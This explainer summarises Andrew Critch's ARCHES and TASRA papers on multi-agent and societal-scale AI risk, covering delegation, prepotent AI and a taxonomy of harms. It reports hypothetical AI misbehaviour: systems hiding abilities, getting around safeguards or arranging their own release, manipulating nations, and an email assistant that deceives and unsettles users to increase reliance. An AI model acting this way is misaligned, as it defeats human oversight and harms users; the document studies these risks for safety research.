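# ARCHES and TASRA: Andrew Critch's papers on multi-agent and societal-scale AI risk

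## The two papers and the case for looking beyond one user and one AI system

Andrew Critch, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, has co-written two papers on how artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm on the largest scale. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) asked how researchers might steer technical work on AI away from human extinction. In *TASRA: a Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI*, Critch and Russell (2023) sorted large harms into six types by who is accountable. Both papers rest on the claim that AI can cause a catastrophe even when no single system or developer is to blame. Most earlier research on such risks had focused on one advanced system that fails to do what people want.

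CHAI announced ARCHES, the earlier of the two papers, on 30 May 2020, and the manuscript is dated 11 June. Critch wrote it with David Krueger, who was then at Mila, a machine-learning institute in Montreal. Their intended readers were AI researchers who already had some interest in human survival and wanted to know where the technical problems lay. Critch and Krueger knew of no other technical research agenda that discussed the subject explicitly and at length. ARCHES covers 29 research directions, notes how each could backfire, and introduces the term "prepotent AI", which means roughly AI that would transform the Earth and that humans could not stop. On his web page for the paper, Critch calls it very far from a final statement.

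ARCHES holds that extinction through AI is physically possible and plausible within this century, but does not argue that it is likely. Nor does it argue that preventing extinction outranks every other ethical aim, or that any of its 29 research directions deserves priority over the rest. Critch later compared fields of research by how much they might help, in a November 2020 post under his own name, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*.

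TASRA followed in June 2023, a few weeks after leading AI scientists and executives signed a public statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Critch and his co-author Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, consider societal-scale harm in general, not only extinction. Societal-scale harm is harm to a whole society, or to so many individuals and groups that it amounts to the same thing.

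### Alignment, safety and existential safety

Both papers start from the problem of alignment, which is making an AI system behave in accordance with the values or intentions of those it serves, whether a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) presents the problem through a simplified model of one human and one machine, which stand for all of humanity and all of its AI, each "construed monolithically". In TASRA, Critch and Russell widen that model, writing that the monolithic view is "not enough". They still consider misalignment of individual systems a problem, but misinformation, election interference and other injustices can also arise when several systems interact, or when people misuse a system that does just what its user asks. They count all of these as threats to a civilisation's ability to function and survive.

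ARCHES also distinguishes safety from existential safety, which it defines as preventing human extinction. Other writers use the term more broadly. Burden and colleagues (2023), in their history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, extend it to any risk whose moral weight is comparable to extinction. Critch and Krueger chose the narrow sense because people can agree fairly easily on what extinction is and that it would be bad, but would argue for a long time about which other futures are equally bad.

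Ordinary safety work only partly overlaps with this aim. Critch and Krueger judged that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to endanger humanity. Solutions to some of those systems' safety problems, such as crashes of self-driving cars, might carry over to far more powerful systems. Other solutions might work on weak systems but fail on strong ones, giving engineers false confidence. Problems that few people consider safety problems, such as fairness and accountability, could become matters of survival once AI has enough influence on the world, much as a badly governed institution can endanger the public today.

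Critch also complained about the vocabulary in a September 2020 podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He said that people worried about extinction had started using "AI safety" as a euphemism, and that he had repeatedly heard colleagues remark that self-driving car navigation "is not really AI safety". He argued that the word "safety" is no longer useful if it does not cover keeping a car from crashing. He also thought that much of what existential safety requires is called ethics, in the sense of principles that let many agents work together without ruining things for one another. A blog post from the following month, *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, reproduces long stretches of the interview.

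### Four kinds of delegation

Critch and Krueger organise ARCHES around delegation (people handing tasks or responsibilities to AI systems) rather than alignment, partly because "alignment" becomes hard to interpret as the number of people and systems grows. It is fairly clear what it means for one system to be aligned with one person, but much less clear when several people want different things. If there are several systems, the word could describe each one separately or all of them together. In the podcast, Critch imagined many people and many AI systems constantly interacting, with some of the people getting poor very fast and others getting rich. He said this would be aligned for some of them. He did not want to avoid the debate over whether such a situation counts as aligned, but thought one could ask whether AI had led to human extinction without settling that debate first.

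The paper names each kind of delegation by the number of human stakeholders, followed by the number of AI systems. A commuter who tells her self-driving car to take her to the office is an example of *single/single* delegation. If she owns a taxi firm and sends out twenty such cars, the delegation is *single/multi*. Each car may reasonably head for the busiest station, but if all twenty do, the rest of the town has no taxis. When four colleagues share one car and disagree about the order of the stops, the delegation is *multi/single*. Rush hour is *multi/multi* because it involves thousands of passengers and cars, and several manufacturers.

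Critch and Krueger use self-driving cars to illustrate the multi/multi case. When two cars meet, at least four agents are involved, the two cars and their two passengers. Each car has to respect the other vehicle while protecting its own passenger well enough to keep them as a customer. With many cars on the road, the manufacturers also have to prevent traffic jams, which result from the traffic as a whole rather than from any one car.

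An institution, such as the taxi firm, can count as one stakeholder if it is united enough for an AI system to treat it as one person. ARCHES treats the question of when an institution is that united as open for research. Several computers count as several AI systems if each is tightly connected internally and only loosely connected to the others.

However many people and AI systems are involved, successful delegation depends on three human abilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how an AI system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain hold of a situation when comprehension and instruction have failed. The commuter needs to know that her car drives badly in snow, give it the right address, and be able to stop it. Critch and Krueger compare this to a chief executive, Alice,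 and her employee Bob. Alice has to know roughly what Bob can do, explain her wishes in a way he understands, and be able to cancel his building access or dismiss him if he begins to behave erratically. They concede that pulling a plug could be called a kind of instruction, but say it is a special kind because it overrides all the others. They chose human abilities rather than properties of machines so that their arguments would not depend on viewing AI systems as agents and so that responsibility would stay with humans.

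These problems get harder as the number of people and AI systems grows. A passenger in rush-hour traffic may need to understand another person's car, and that person has a claim to privacy. Control also gets harder. Just as a hospital can safely give one doctor a sick day but not necessarily all of them on the same day, a procedure that safely shuts down one AI system may be dangerous when people apply it to every system at once.

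### How one user and one system become many

Critch and Krueger think that even if society perfected the single/single case, several pressures would work against staying there. Suppose a company builds a powerful AI system that reliably does what the company wants. Outsiders now have a strong motive to own the system or share control of it. The creators may also disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never been confident of success and so had never settled the question. In either case, the system ends up with several stakeholders instead of one. The number of systems grows too, since the creators can make money by selling copies, and rival research groups that have seen what is possible have intellectual and commercial reasons to reproduce it.

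Critch and Krueger conclude that soon after people learn to delegate effectively to a single powerful AI system, there will likely be incentives for more stakeholders to share control of it, for its makers or others to replicate it, or both. They call this the multiplicity thesis. They argue from people's motives, without data, and give no date beyond "soon after". People can also resist incentives. A company might keep its system secret and refuse to sell it, for example. But the pressures do not depend on one another, so all of them would have to fail for the single/single case to last. A company that sells no copies still has rivals, and one without rivals may still face a government that wants some control.

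The order in which discoveries arrive then matters, so ARCHES separates the benefits of research from the benefits of deployment. Single/single research helps all later work, just as understanding cars is necessary for understanding traffic. Deployment can have the opposite effect. Suppose a breakthrough allows several firms to release systems that each serve a different client faithfully, while multi/multi delegation remains poorly understood. Releasing them immediately creates a multi/multi situation, and their designers have not accounted for how the systems will affect one another. Errors are likely, and if the systems are powerful enough in combination, some will be dangerous. Societies usually correct premature deployment by learning from the damage, but they cannot do this if an error kills everyone.

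In the podcast interview, Critch argued that a company cannot ship a powerful system that does not do what anybody wants, so it will release the product as soon as it solves single/single alignment. Such solutions "sort of shorten the timeline", and the time for working out multi/multi problems ends with the release. He compared the danger to pollution. A driver gets to work on time and suffers a tiny part of the harm from the exhaust, while everyone else suffers the rest. AI systems that each serve their own users well could harm everyone in the same way.

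In the comments under Critch's November post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned this reasoning as it applied to research on keeping AI systems reliable in conditions unlike those of their training. He suggested that developers weigh several qualities together and might release a system once, for example, its reliability and speed add up to some threshold. Progress on reliability would then lead to the release of more reliable systems. Critch replied that reliability matters so much in real decisions that it can be treated as the only factor. On that view, developers release at a roughly fixed level of reliability, and research mostly makes them release sooner. The disagreement is about how companies decide when to release, and neither man cited evidence about that here. If Christiano's model is closer to the truth, the harm from early deployment has to be weighed against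 the benefit of deploying better systems.

### Preparing in advance

Critch and Krueger argue both sides of whether existing institutions would cope if single/single methods spread before anyone has technical methods for the multi/multi case. On the optimistic view, people would coordinate by non-technical means, as they have before. In 1987, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which banned the production of the refrigerant and aerosol chemicals known as CFCs, only 14 years after scientists discovered that CFCs damage the ozone layer. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a community with no formal hierarchy that worked by "rough consensus and running code", developed the basic protocols of the internet.

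ARCHES gives two historical examples that support the pessimistic view. The first is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which competing firms' stock-trading algorithms set off by interacting with one another. Critch and Russell use it as an example of harm for which no one in particular was responsible, and they put the fall in the US stock market's value at over $1 trillion within minutes. People were able to intervene afterwards and reverse the damage. The second example is the First World War, in which military leaders had not adapted their tactics to the machine gun and mustard gas, and casualties were unprecedented.

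The two sets of cases differ mainly in speed. Diplomats had fourteen years to deal with CFCs, whereas the crash was over before anyone could have met to discuss it. It ended tolerably because the damage was to share prices, which can recover. Critch and Krueger illustrate the same worry with a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of all humans can suddenly think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might flourish. But if the parts of the economy that sped up most were also the most polluting, the environment could collapse quickly, and the upheaval might tempt many groups to seize power by force. They suggest that the spread of powerful single/single systems could be destabilising in a similar way.

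Christiano's position is close to the optimistic one. He argued in the same comments that firms and governments could put aligned AI to work as they now put people to work, and that AI systems representing individuals could deal with one another through markets and democracies. Critch answered that "turning up the volume" on everybody's individual agency does not automatically make a society healthier or better able to survive. He thinks an AI system also has to fit into the society around it by being transparent, visibly beneficial and visibly fair, because otherwise people will fight over what it is doing and whom it favours.

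ARCHES does not decide between the two views. Critch and Krueger say that a prediction is beyond their scope. They instead make what they expressly call a value judgement, that it is wise to think in technical detail about multi/multi problems and possible solutions before the world becomes unstable enough to need them. They think pessimism is most useful when it prevents what it predicts. Unlike a forecast of disaster, their recommendation would not turn out false if institutions coped. Even someone who expects coordination to succeed can accept it, so long as failure would be terrible and preparation takes a reasonable amount of effort.

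The judgement gives no guidance on how to divide effort between multi/multi problems and alignment, which the same paper calls the "first and simplest prerequisite" for bringing highly intelligent AI into society safely. Speaking for himself in replies to Christiano, Critch put the largest share of his probability of existential failure on causes other than individual systems being misaligned with their users or creators.

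## ARCHES: how AI could end human survival, and which research might help

Critch and Krueger define the dangerous kind of AI by its effect on the world, so that they can discuss extinction without predicting what form advanced AI will take. An AI system is *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth in a way that humans could not stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to try. The change must also be at least as great as the one humanity has made so far, including the agricultural and industrial revolutions. People might still be able to steer the change, since altering its course does not count as stopping it.

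ARCHES defines an "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not the units cooperate. Thousands of programs belonging to rival firms could therefore be prepotent together even if none is prepotent alone.

### Prepotent AI and misaligned prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger name three abilities that could each make a system prepotent. One is *technological autonomy*, the ability to outdo the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers. Such a system might build prepotent machines, or expand its own activities until people could not resist them, just as animals cannot resist human industry. Another is *replication speed*, the ability to copy itself and use up physical resources before anyone can intervene. A virus can kill a large animal this way without being more intelligent than its host, because it only has to get past the immune system. The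 last is *social acumen*, the ability to manipulate nations into giving up control of their resources. Critch and Krueger cite the Holocaust, which one man's words helped bring about, as a precedent for the power of words alone.

Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid starting from "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. A system does not need all of those skills to be dangerous, as the virus example shows. Bostrom's arguments that a superintelligence would be unstoppable also seem to assume that it behaves roughly like a rational agent pursuing goals, and they did not want to depend on that assumption. In its announcement of the paper, CHAI described prepotence as weaker than superintelligence, likely to arrive earlier, and sufficient for a threat that is "arguably inevitable". ARCHES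 is more reserved, and asks why anyone should take the risk when people could build highly beneficial AI that is not prepotent.

*Misaligned prepotent AI* (MPAI) is prepotent AI whose deployment would make human survival impossible. This is a very low standard for alignment, since a prepotent system that left a few thousand people alive in misery would not count as misaligned. Critch and Krueger chose extinction as the threshold because it is easy to agree on, the same reason they gave for their definition of existential safety. A system can also become MPAI after its release, for example by acquiring new abilities, and they count that moment as a deployment too.

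### The human fragility argument

A prepotent system could kill people even if nobody built it to do so. Critch and Krueger call their reasoning the human fragility argument. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and the right temperature, air pressure and radiation levels, whereas machines already work under the sea, in space and on Mars. A prepotent system would, by definition, change the Earth on a global scale, and humans could not stop it. Many kinds of change, if they continued long enough, would remove at least one of the conditions that people need. Any particular path to that result is unlikely, but there are so many that the chance of ending up on one of them is much higher. Critch and Krueger conclude that humans would probably not survive a prepotent system unless someone made an effort to make it safe.

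The argument is weak where ARCHES compares AI systems to planets. It expects an "arbitrarily generated" prepotent system to be deadly, just as an arbitrarily generated planet would be. But engineers do not pick AI systems at random. They build them for customers who need a habitable environment, and they discard many versions that do harm. Most possible arrangements of aircraft parts would crash, too, but that is very little evidence about the safety of a plane that engineers designed.

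Critch and Krueger largely concede this. They write that the danger depends on the distribution the system is drawn from, which depends on how much coordinated effort people put into safety. If AI researchers as a whole took up the problem of preserving human life, that might be enough. They leave open whether less care would be enough. The argument therefore gives no probability of extinction for the systems that people would actually build.

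Ordinary engineering experience might be a poor guide, since engineers could not learn from a first error that killed everyone. ARCHES cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that catastrophic failures are to be expected in complex systems whose parts are tightly coupled. It also cites studies of organisations, such as air traffic control and nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, that manage great hazards with very few failures. Those good records span decades, but a prepotent system would have to preserve the conditions for human life indefinitely.

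The comparison with a random planet fits best when nobody directed safety work at the actual danger. A team that does not realise its system will become prepotent will have designed its precautions for a weaker system. If the danger comes from several companies' products acting together, there may have been no precautions against that.

### How such a system could come to be deployed

Critch and Krueger sort the ways in which MPAI could come into use by asking a series of questions about its developers:

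1. Was no single team mainly responsible? If so, they call it *uncoordinated development*. For example, one group releases a powerful system that lacks some crucial ability, and another group publishes an algorithm from which the system acquires it.
2. Did the team fail to see that the technology was or would become prepotent? This is *unrecognised prepotence*. A system might hide its abilities, either because developers had unintentionally selected for systems that look harmless or because it had learned to get around their safeguards.
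3. Did the team know about the power but fail to see the misalignment? This is *unrecognised misalignment*. The developers may have meant to use the system for some great and permanent good.
4. Did the deployment happen against the team's wishes? *Involuntary deployment* covers accidents, theft by hackers or soldiers, and a system that arranges its own release. It also covers a system that becomes deadly because a war has left humanity less able to withstand its effects.
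5. Any case that remains is *voluntary deployment*, whether from indifference to human survival, from malice, or because someone has talked the developers into it with confusing moral arguments.

Every case fits one of the five types, because the last type covers whatever the others leave out. However, the order of the questions affects which type a case falls under. If a team underestimates its system and thieves then release it, the case counts as unrecognised prepotence, although better security would also have prevented it. The five types therefore do not correspond neatly to five remedies.

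ARCHES lists four social conditions that make these events more likely, without claiming that the list is complete. In an *unsafe development race*, competing teams move resources from safety to speed. With *economic displacement*, automated companies take over so much of the economy that people lose their bargaining power. *Human enfeeblement* means that people's minds and bodies weaken because machines do too much for them, until they mismanage the dangerous technologies they have inherited. Critch and Krueger suggest monitoring attention span, literacy, numeracy and working memory to detect any decline. The fourth condition is *impaired discussion* of the risk, through false alarms, party politics, secrecy or association with science fiction. They propose no technical research to address it, but suggest that social science might help.

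### Twenty-nine research directions and four objectives

ARCHES groups its 29 research directions by four kinds of delegation. Twelve concern one person and one AI system, eight concern one person and several systems, five concern several people and one system, and four concern several of each. Each group is ordered from comprehension to instruction to control. A direction that would help in several places appears only at the earliest, because Critch and Krueger expect discoveries to carry forward. This partly explains why only nine directions address the multi-stakeholder case, even though the paper stresses it. For the control of several AI systems by one person, Critch and Krueger describe problems but leave it to the reader to find research that could solve them.

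For each research direction, Critch and Krueger give an analogy from human life, a story about how the research could reduce the risk of extinction, and existing work to build on. They also state how the research could do harm. This follows a 2018 proposal by the ACM Future of Computing Academy, a group of computer scientists, that peer reviewers should require authors to discuss both the positive and negative effects of their work. Critch and Krueger did not exclude directions with possible side effects, because that would have left them with "a very empty document".

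Transparency research could either reduce or increase the risk. Tools for inspecting an AI system could help developers notice that it is dangerous before they release it. The same tools could also let engineers build far more complex systems, and might then fail on the most powerful ones. If developers train a system to give explanations that people find convincing, they may in effect train it to deceive. Some research directions also conflict with each other. One would let a committee that oversees an AI system talk without the system learning what was said, while another would have the system model the committee's deliberations to serve it better. ARCHES lists such conflicts without weighing them, and calls its method of assessment "very far from maturity".

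They also set out four objectives for cases with several stakeholders:

- *Facilitating collaborative governance* means making it easier for governments, companies and other groups to exchange reliable information and commitments when they oversee AI.
- *Avoiding races by sharing control* means making joint oversight of a system attractive enough that rivals feel less pressure to be first.
- *Reducing idiosyncratic risk-taking* means using each group to check the risks that another would run for its own ends. A political faction might accept some danger to the public for the sake of its programme, but its partners would share the danger without wanting the programme.
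- *Existential safety systems* are organisations of people, machines or both that exist mainly to protect humanity, for example by watching for dangerous manufacturing capabilities or by shutting down hazardous systems.

Critch and Krueger recognize that more collaboration can have drawbacks. Companies that share control of a system may collude against the public, which is why antitrust law matters here. Members of a large committee may each think that safety is someone else's job. A body with the power to monitor the whole world could abuse that power.

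### A plan for people who disagree

Direction 24 concerns stakeholders who cannot settle their differences but still need a common plan. For differences of belief, it builds on a result from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017). That paper considers a machine that acts for two people and follows a *Pareto-optimal* plan, meaning that no change would make it better for one person without making it worse for the other. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, if the two people share the same beliefs, such a plan maximises a fixed weighted sum of their interests. Critch and Russell proved that this no longer holds if the two people's beliefs differ.

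In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30 points, half a cake at 20 and no cake at zero. Alice thinks the cake has a 90% chance of being red and a 10% chance of being green, while Bob believes the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake would give each of them 20 points. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a 90% chance of 30 points, which is worth 27. Both therefore prefer this plan, which is in effect a bet on the cake's colour.

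No fixed weights can produce that plan. With equal weights, for instance, the robot would always split the cake. Critch and Russell showed that the robot must instead choose the action that maximises

(Alice's starting weight × the probability she gave to what the robot has seen × her expected benefit) + (Bob's starting weight × the probability he gave to it × his expected benefit),

with each expected benefit calculated from that person's own beliefs. If both start with a weight of one half and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, a ratio of 9 to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while splitting it scores only 10. The effect accumulates. If the two disagreed just as sharply about a second, unrelated event and Alice was right again, the ratio would be 81 to 1.

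Before anyone sees the cake, this looks fair, because the starting weights are equal, the terms are symmetrical, and each person expects to gain. Afterwards Bob has nothing. If the robot goes on working for them both, it will give his wishes a ninth of the weight it gives Alice's because he was wrong about the colour. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, an earlier version of the work, admitted that this is somewhat counterintuitive. One might expect the machine to put more trust in the better forecaster's predictions, but it must also give more weight to her desires. If Alice and Bob refuse such terms, they pass up a plan that both would have preferred.

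Part of the attraction is an illusion, however, because Alice and Bob expect 54 points between them, but one will get 30 and the other nothing. Splitting would have given them 40 in total, so whatever the true odds are, at least one of them would have done better on average by splitting. The theorem takes both forecasts at face value, assuming that the two people know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Critch noted that this assumption is unrealistic if one of them has seen evidence that the other has not.

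The result also does not determine the starting weights. A machine that serves only Alice is Pareto-optimal too, so the parties still have to bargain, and they may misstate their beliefs to get better terms. Critch and Russell hoped that work of this kind would make two nations more willing to share a powerful AI system than to race each other to build one. But they added that the parties must stay willing to uphold the agreement after its implicit bets have been settled. A country that has lost most of its influence over the shared system has a reason to leave and build its own, so the plan that was most attractive at the signing could restart the race. Critch and Krueger also note that if machines can find acceptable plans for people who disagree about the facts, people may have less reason to find out who is right.

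### Which research should come first

In his November 2020 post, Critch gave ten existing fields scores out of 10, which he called "entirely subjective". The "neglect" score measures how far a field's technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed. He also used "existential safety" more broadly than in ARCHES, to include risks as morally serious as extinction.

| Field | What it studies | Helpfulness to existential safety | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect expected in 2030 |
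|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for the effects of machine learning | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Interpretability | Making AI systems' reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Algorithms for making group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Human-robot interaction | How people and machines work together | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Fairness | Preventing unfair automated decisions | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
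| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended harm while pursuing a task | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Agent foundations | The basic theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Preference learning | Learning what people want | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Reliability in unfamiliar conditions | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

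The scores follow from Critch's view of how technical work influences politics. He thinks researchers help most when they anticipate what the public will demand of AI companies and show in advance that the companies can comply. A company can more easily dismiss a demand as impossible when the necessary technique is ten years away than when it is one year away or already exists. Interpretability scores well mainly because institutions that rely heavily on AI may otherwise become too opaque to cooperate with one another. Accountability research might lead people to ask why the law lets a technology company experiment privately with dangerous AI when a drug company needs permission to develop a virus. Preference learning scores 1 because Critch expected companies to use it mostly to sell products and advertisements.

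Daniel Filan, commenting on Critch's post, objected that public demands are often unjust or ineffective, for example when established firms shape regulation to keep out competitors. Critch answered that he valued Europe's data protection law because it was the start of governments deciding what companies may design their systems to do, not because it was typical of public demands.

The low scores for alignment-related work also rest on a claim about incentives, which Critch discussed in a September 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah summarised the interview in his Alignment Newsletter. The claim is that companies have strong commercial reasons to make a system do what its user wants, so that work will get done, but often nobody is responsible for preventing harm that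 arises when many people and systems interact. Shah's summary gives the example of a patient who receives a huge medical bill because nobody filled in an authorisation form. The patient, the doctor's office and others could each have prevented it, but it was nobody's job. Critch therefore advised researchers with no preference to choose multi-stakeholder delegation over transparency, and transparency over robustness. He thought it far more important that they choose relevant work they find enriching.

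His co-author on ARCHES did not accept the premise, and wrote in a comment on the newsletter that economic incentives would not get single/single alignment solved "well-enough, soon enough". Shah also doubted it. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failed *intent alignment*, meaning that AI systems do not try to do what people want, at about 10% if people concerned with the long-term future made no special effort to prevent it. This was a personal estimate, and the estimates he had heard from others ranged from below 1% to 80%.

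Shah was inclined to give the multi-stakeholder risks about the same importance, whereas Critch thought them far more likely to cause extinction. Shah reasoned that governments, regulators and security services already work against such dangers, especially any that could plausibly kill everyone. He also thought that societies had mostly solved similar problems through governance, with little help from technical research, and that an hour of work would currently achieve more on intent alignment. But he estimated that the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, was already putting ten to a hundred times as much effort into intent alignment. He was unsure which field to recommend to someone with technical skills. In the discussion that followed, he acknowledged that his optimism assumed no sudden, enormous jump in capabilities, and that the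 failure of institutions on climate change was evidence against his view.

In a comment on Critch's November post, Shah made a different objection, which accepts Critch's goal of meeting public demands. Suppose the public demands that chatbots almost never deceive people into thinking they are human. Developers would have to work out which behaviour satisfies the demand, train the system to behave that way, and make sure it still does so in new situations. The training step is close to preference learning, and the last step is robustness, the two fields Critch had scored lowest. The objection is strong because showing that companies can meet a demand requires methods for meeting it. Critch could still say that industry will develop those methods anyway, which leads back to the dispute about incentives.

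Critch did not reply to Shah there, but his answers to other commenters are relevant to the dispute. He told Christiano that existential risk would not fall below about 3% or 1% unless developers built AI systems to fit into society from the start. When the researcher Vanessa Kosoy asked for more detailed arguments, he offered a follow-up post about processes, such as market competition, that continue largely regardless of who takes part. He attributed most of his probability of human extinction from advanced AI to such processes.

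## TASRA: sorting large-scale harms by who is accountable

ARCHES examines how one kind of system, prepotent AI, could come into use. In TASRA, Critch and Russell start by supposing that AI technology has harmed a whole society, then ask whether a united group made the technology and, if so, what that group expected or intended. They use the answers to sort every such harm into one of six types.

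The method comes from *fault tree analysis* in safety engineering. Engineers put the event they want to avoid at the root of a tree, and each branching point tests a condition, such as whether a valve works. The ends of the branches cover every way the event could happen if the answers at each branching point cover all the possibilities, as yes/no answers do. Engineering fault trees can also show that an event requires two failures at once, as when a fire needs both fuel and a spark. TASRA's tree is simpler and gives each harm exactly one place.

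Critch and Russell think a taxonomy is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions. They warn that an exhaustive one may do neither. For example, sorting harms by whether they occur on a prime-numbered day of the month would cover every case but would be useless. They chose to sort by accountability because it bears on where to look for emerging risks and which policies might work. A 2015 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy assumed that the creators of an AI system share one intention, so it did not cover harm from several systems built for different purposes. When Critch announced TASRA online, he hoped it would make the case for logically exhaustive arguments about risk, which he thought people outside his own community often undervalue.

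The tree has five questions, and like the five-way tree in ARCHES it begins by asking whether any single group was responsible.

| Question | Answer | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Is a unified group, such as a company, army or social movement, primarily accountable for creating the technology? | No | Type 1: diffusion of responsibility |
| 2. If so, do the creators expect a major impact on society? | No | Type 2: bigger than expected |
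| 3. If so, do they expect a substantial risk to society? | No | Type 3: worse than expected |
| 4. If so, do they intend to harm anyone? | No | Type 4: willful indifference |
| 5. If so, are they mainly acting for a state? | No | Type 5: criminal weaponization |
| | Yes | Type 6: state weaponization |

### Harm with no one in particular to blame

Type 1 includes the flash crash of 2010 and the story of the production web, a set of automated companies that no longer need people. In another of the paper's stories, which is closer to present technology, scientists publish an algorithm that predicts facts about people from public and purchasable data. Employers use it to predict whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year. Innocent people who resemble past offenders cannot find work, and more of them steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm, which directs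 them towards the unemployed, and social media posts about the arrests then feed back into its predictions. Courts try to ban it on privacy grounds but struggle because much of the information is public.

Critch and Russell want governments to regulate algorithms as they regulate food and drugs. People can't detect traces of lead in a meal, but over time lead in food can damage the minds of a whole population, so a public body has to test for it. Testing algorithms would first require a way to classify them. Critch and Russell suggest something like UML, a standard notation that software engineers use to diagram a system's structure and its interactions with people. Companies would also file auditable reports on their use of computing power, as they already do for money and controlled substances. The paper cites a proposal that Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, made to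 a US Senate committee in April 2023. It would require companies to report computing clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10²⁷ bit operations, and models with more than 100 billion parameters.

The comparison with food is weak here because a food regulator tests one product at a time, and in a Type 1 case every product might pass. Critch and Russell acknowledge this and call for one or more institutions to monitor how computing systems interact worldwide, including whether humanity could still shut them down or redirect them. They leave open whether the public, governments, an international organisation or a professional body should see the results. They expect that judging the results will take a new discipline that combines control theory, economics, law and other fields.

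In 2023 Critch and Russell found no pervasive regulator of algorithms in the United States and little outside oversight of technology companies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). These powers apply to individual providers, so they do not supply the worldwide view of interactions that Critch and Russell wanted.

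### Harm that the makers did not intend

In a Type 2 story, a chatbot helps people talk about personal worries. A six-month test goes well, and a free version appears online. It becomes far more popular than anyone expected, and over half of people in their twenties come to use it regularly. The bot often advises users to "get some distance from their stressors". The test had not recruited groups of friends, but now whole groups hear the same advice, and many decide together to leave their jobs or colleges. Unemployment rises and education suffers.

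Critch and Russell propose *scope sensitivity*, the idea that a system should behave differently depending on how many copies of it are running. A bot that sends one person to Central Park for lunch gives that person a pleasant walk, but the park becomes unbearable if a million copies each send someone. Every copy therefore needs a rough idea of how many others there are, which requires some communication between them, perhaps through human overseers. This would be hard to arrange in the paper's story, where people can download the bot and run it offline.

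Another proposal is to restrict a system's impact by barring it from influencing some feature of society, such as the unemployment rate. The system might use an internal model of the world to predict which actions would affect that feature. Or it might learn from a signal from a trusted outside source, much as people respect "mind your own business" without hearing the reasons. Critch and Russell noted in 2023 that researchers had hardly tried such methods in real settings and had not applied them to language systems.

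In Type 3 cases, the makers expect a large, beneficial effect but cause harm instead. In TASRA's example, a company with over a billion users releases an assistant that drafts emails and privately explains to the user why each draft is wise. The assistant learns from how often people send its drafts, and they send more when its explanations make them nervous. It might suggest that Julia could be jealous if she heard about an earlier appointment with Kevin. Over the years, people become secretive and easily offended. The company had measured how much people used the assistant but had never asked them how they felt about their email.

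Critch and Russell use the term *racketeering* for this behaviour, in which the system creates problems for its users that make them depend on it more. One partial remedy is an *assistance game*, a design in which the system aims to serve a person's preferences but is uncertain what they are and must learn them from the person's behaviour. This discourages deception, because a deceived person's behaviour is less reliable evidence of what they prefer. The method can still fail if the designers set up the game wrongly, and in its simplest form it does not deal with a system that changes what people want. It also concerns only one user, whereas much of the damage in the email story falls on the people who receive the messages. Protecting them would require a game with at least four players (the system, its creators, its users and the rest of society), which the paper does not develop.

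The Type 4 story is about a technology company, X-corp, that automatically tests variations of its product and keeps those that attract more users. The process settles on a profitable strategy in which users cause problems for one another and then need X-corp's tools to solve them. Some employees complain, but it never seems convenient to change the strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors find nothing because nobody can understand the testing system, and no law requires it to be understandable.

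Critch and Russell therefore want AI systems whose decisions people can interpret. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that engineers should build understandable models from the start, and that explaining opaque ones afterwards may perpetuate bad practice. An interpretable system would remove X-corp's excuse, but someone would still need the power to order the audit and act on it. Critch and Russell likewise see the problem mainly as one of establishing a new "social contract", under which companies that deploy interactive algorithms are continually examined, as food and drug companies are.

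The email company and X-corp do much the same thing to their users, but they fall under different types because X-corp's staff have noticed the harm and its managers carry on. The email company could move from Type 3 to Type 4 if it learned what its assistant was doing and left the code unchanged.

### Harm on purpose

The paper gives no stories for Type 5, since readers can easily imagine criminals using AI to cause harm. Someone could modify the software for delivery drones so that the drones carry explosives, or alter a therapy program so that it causes trauma.

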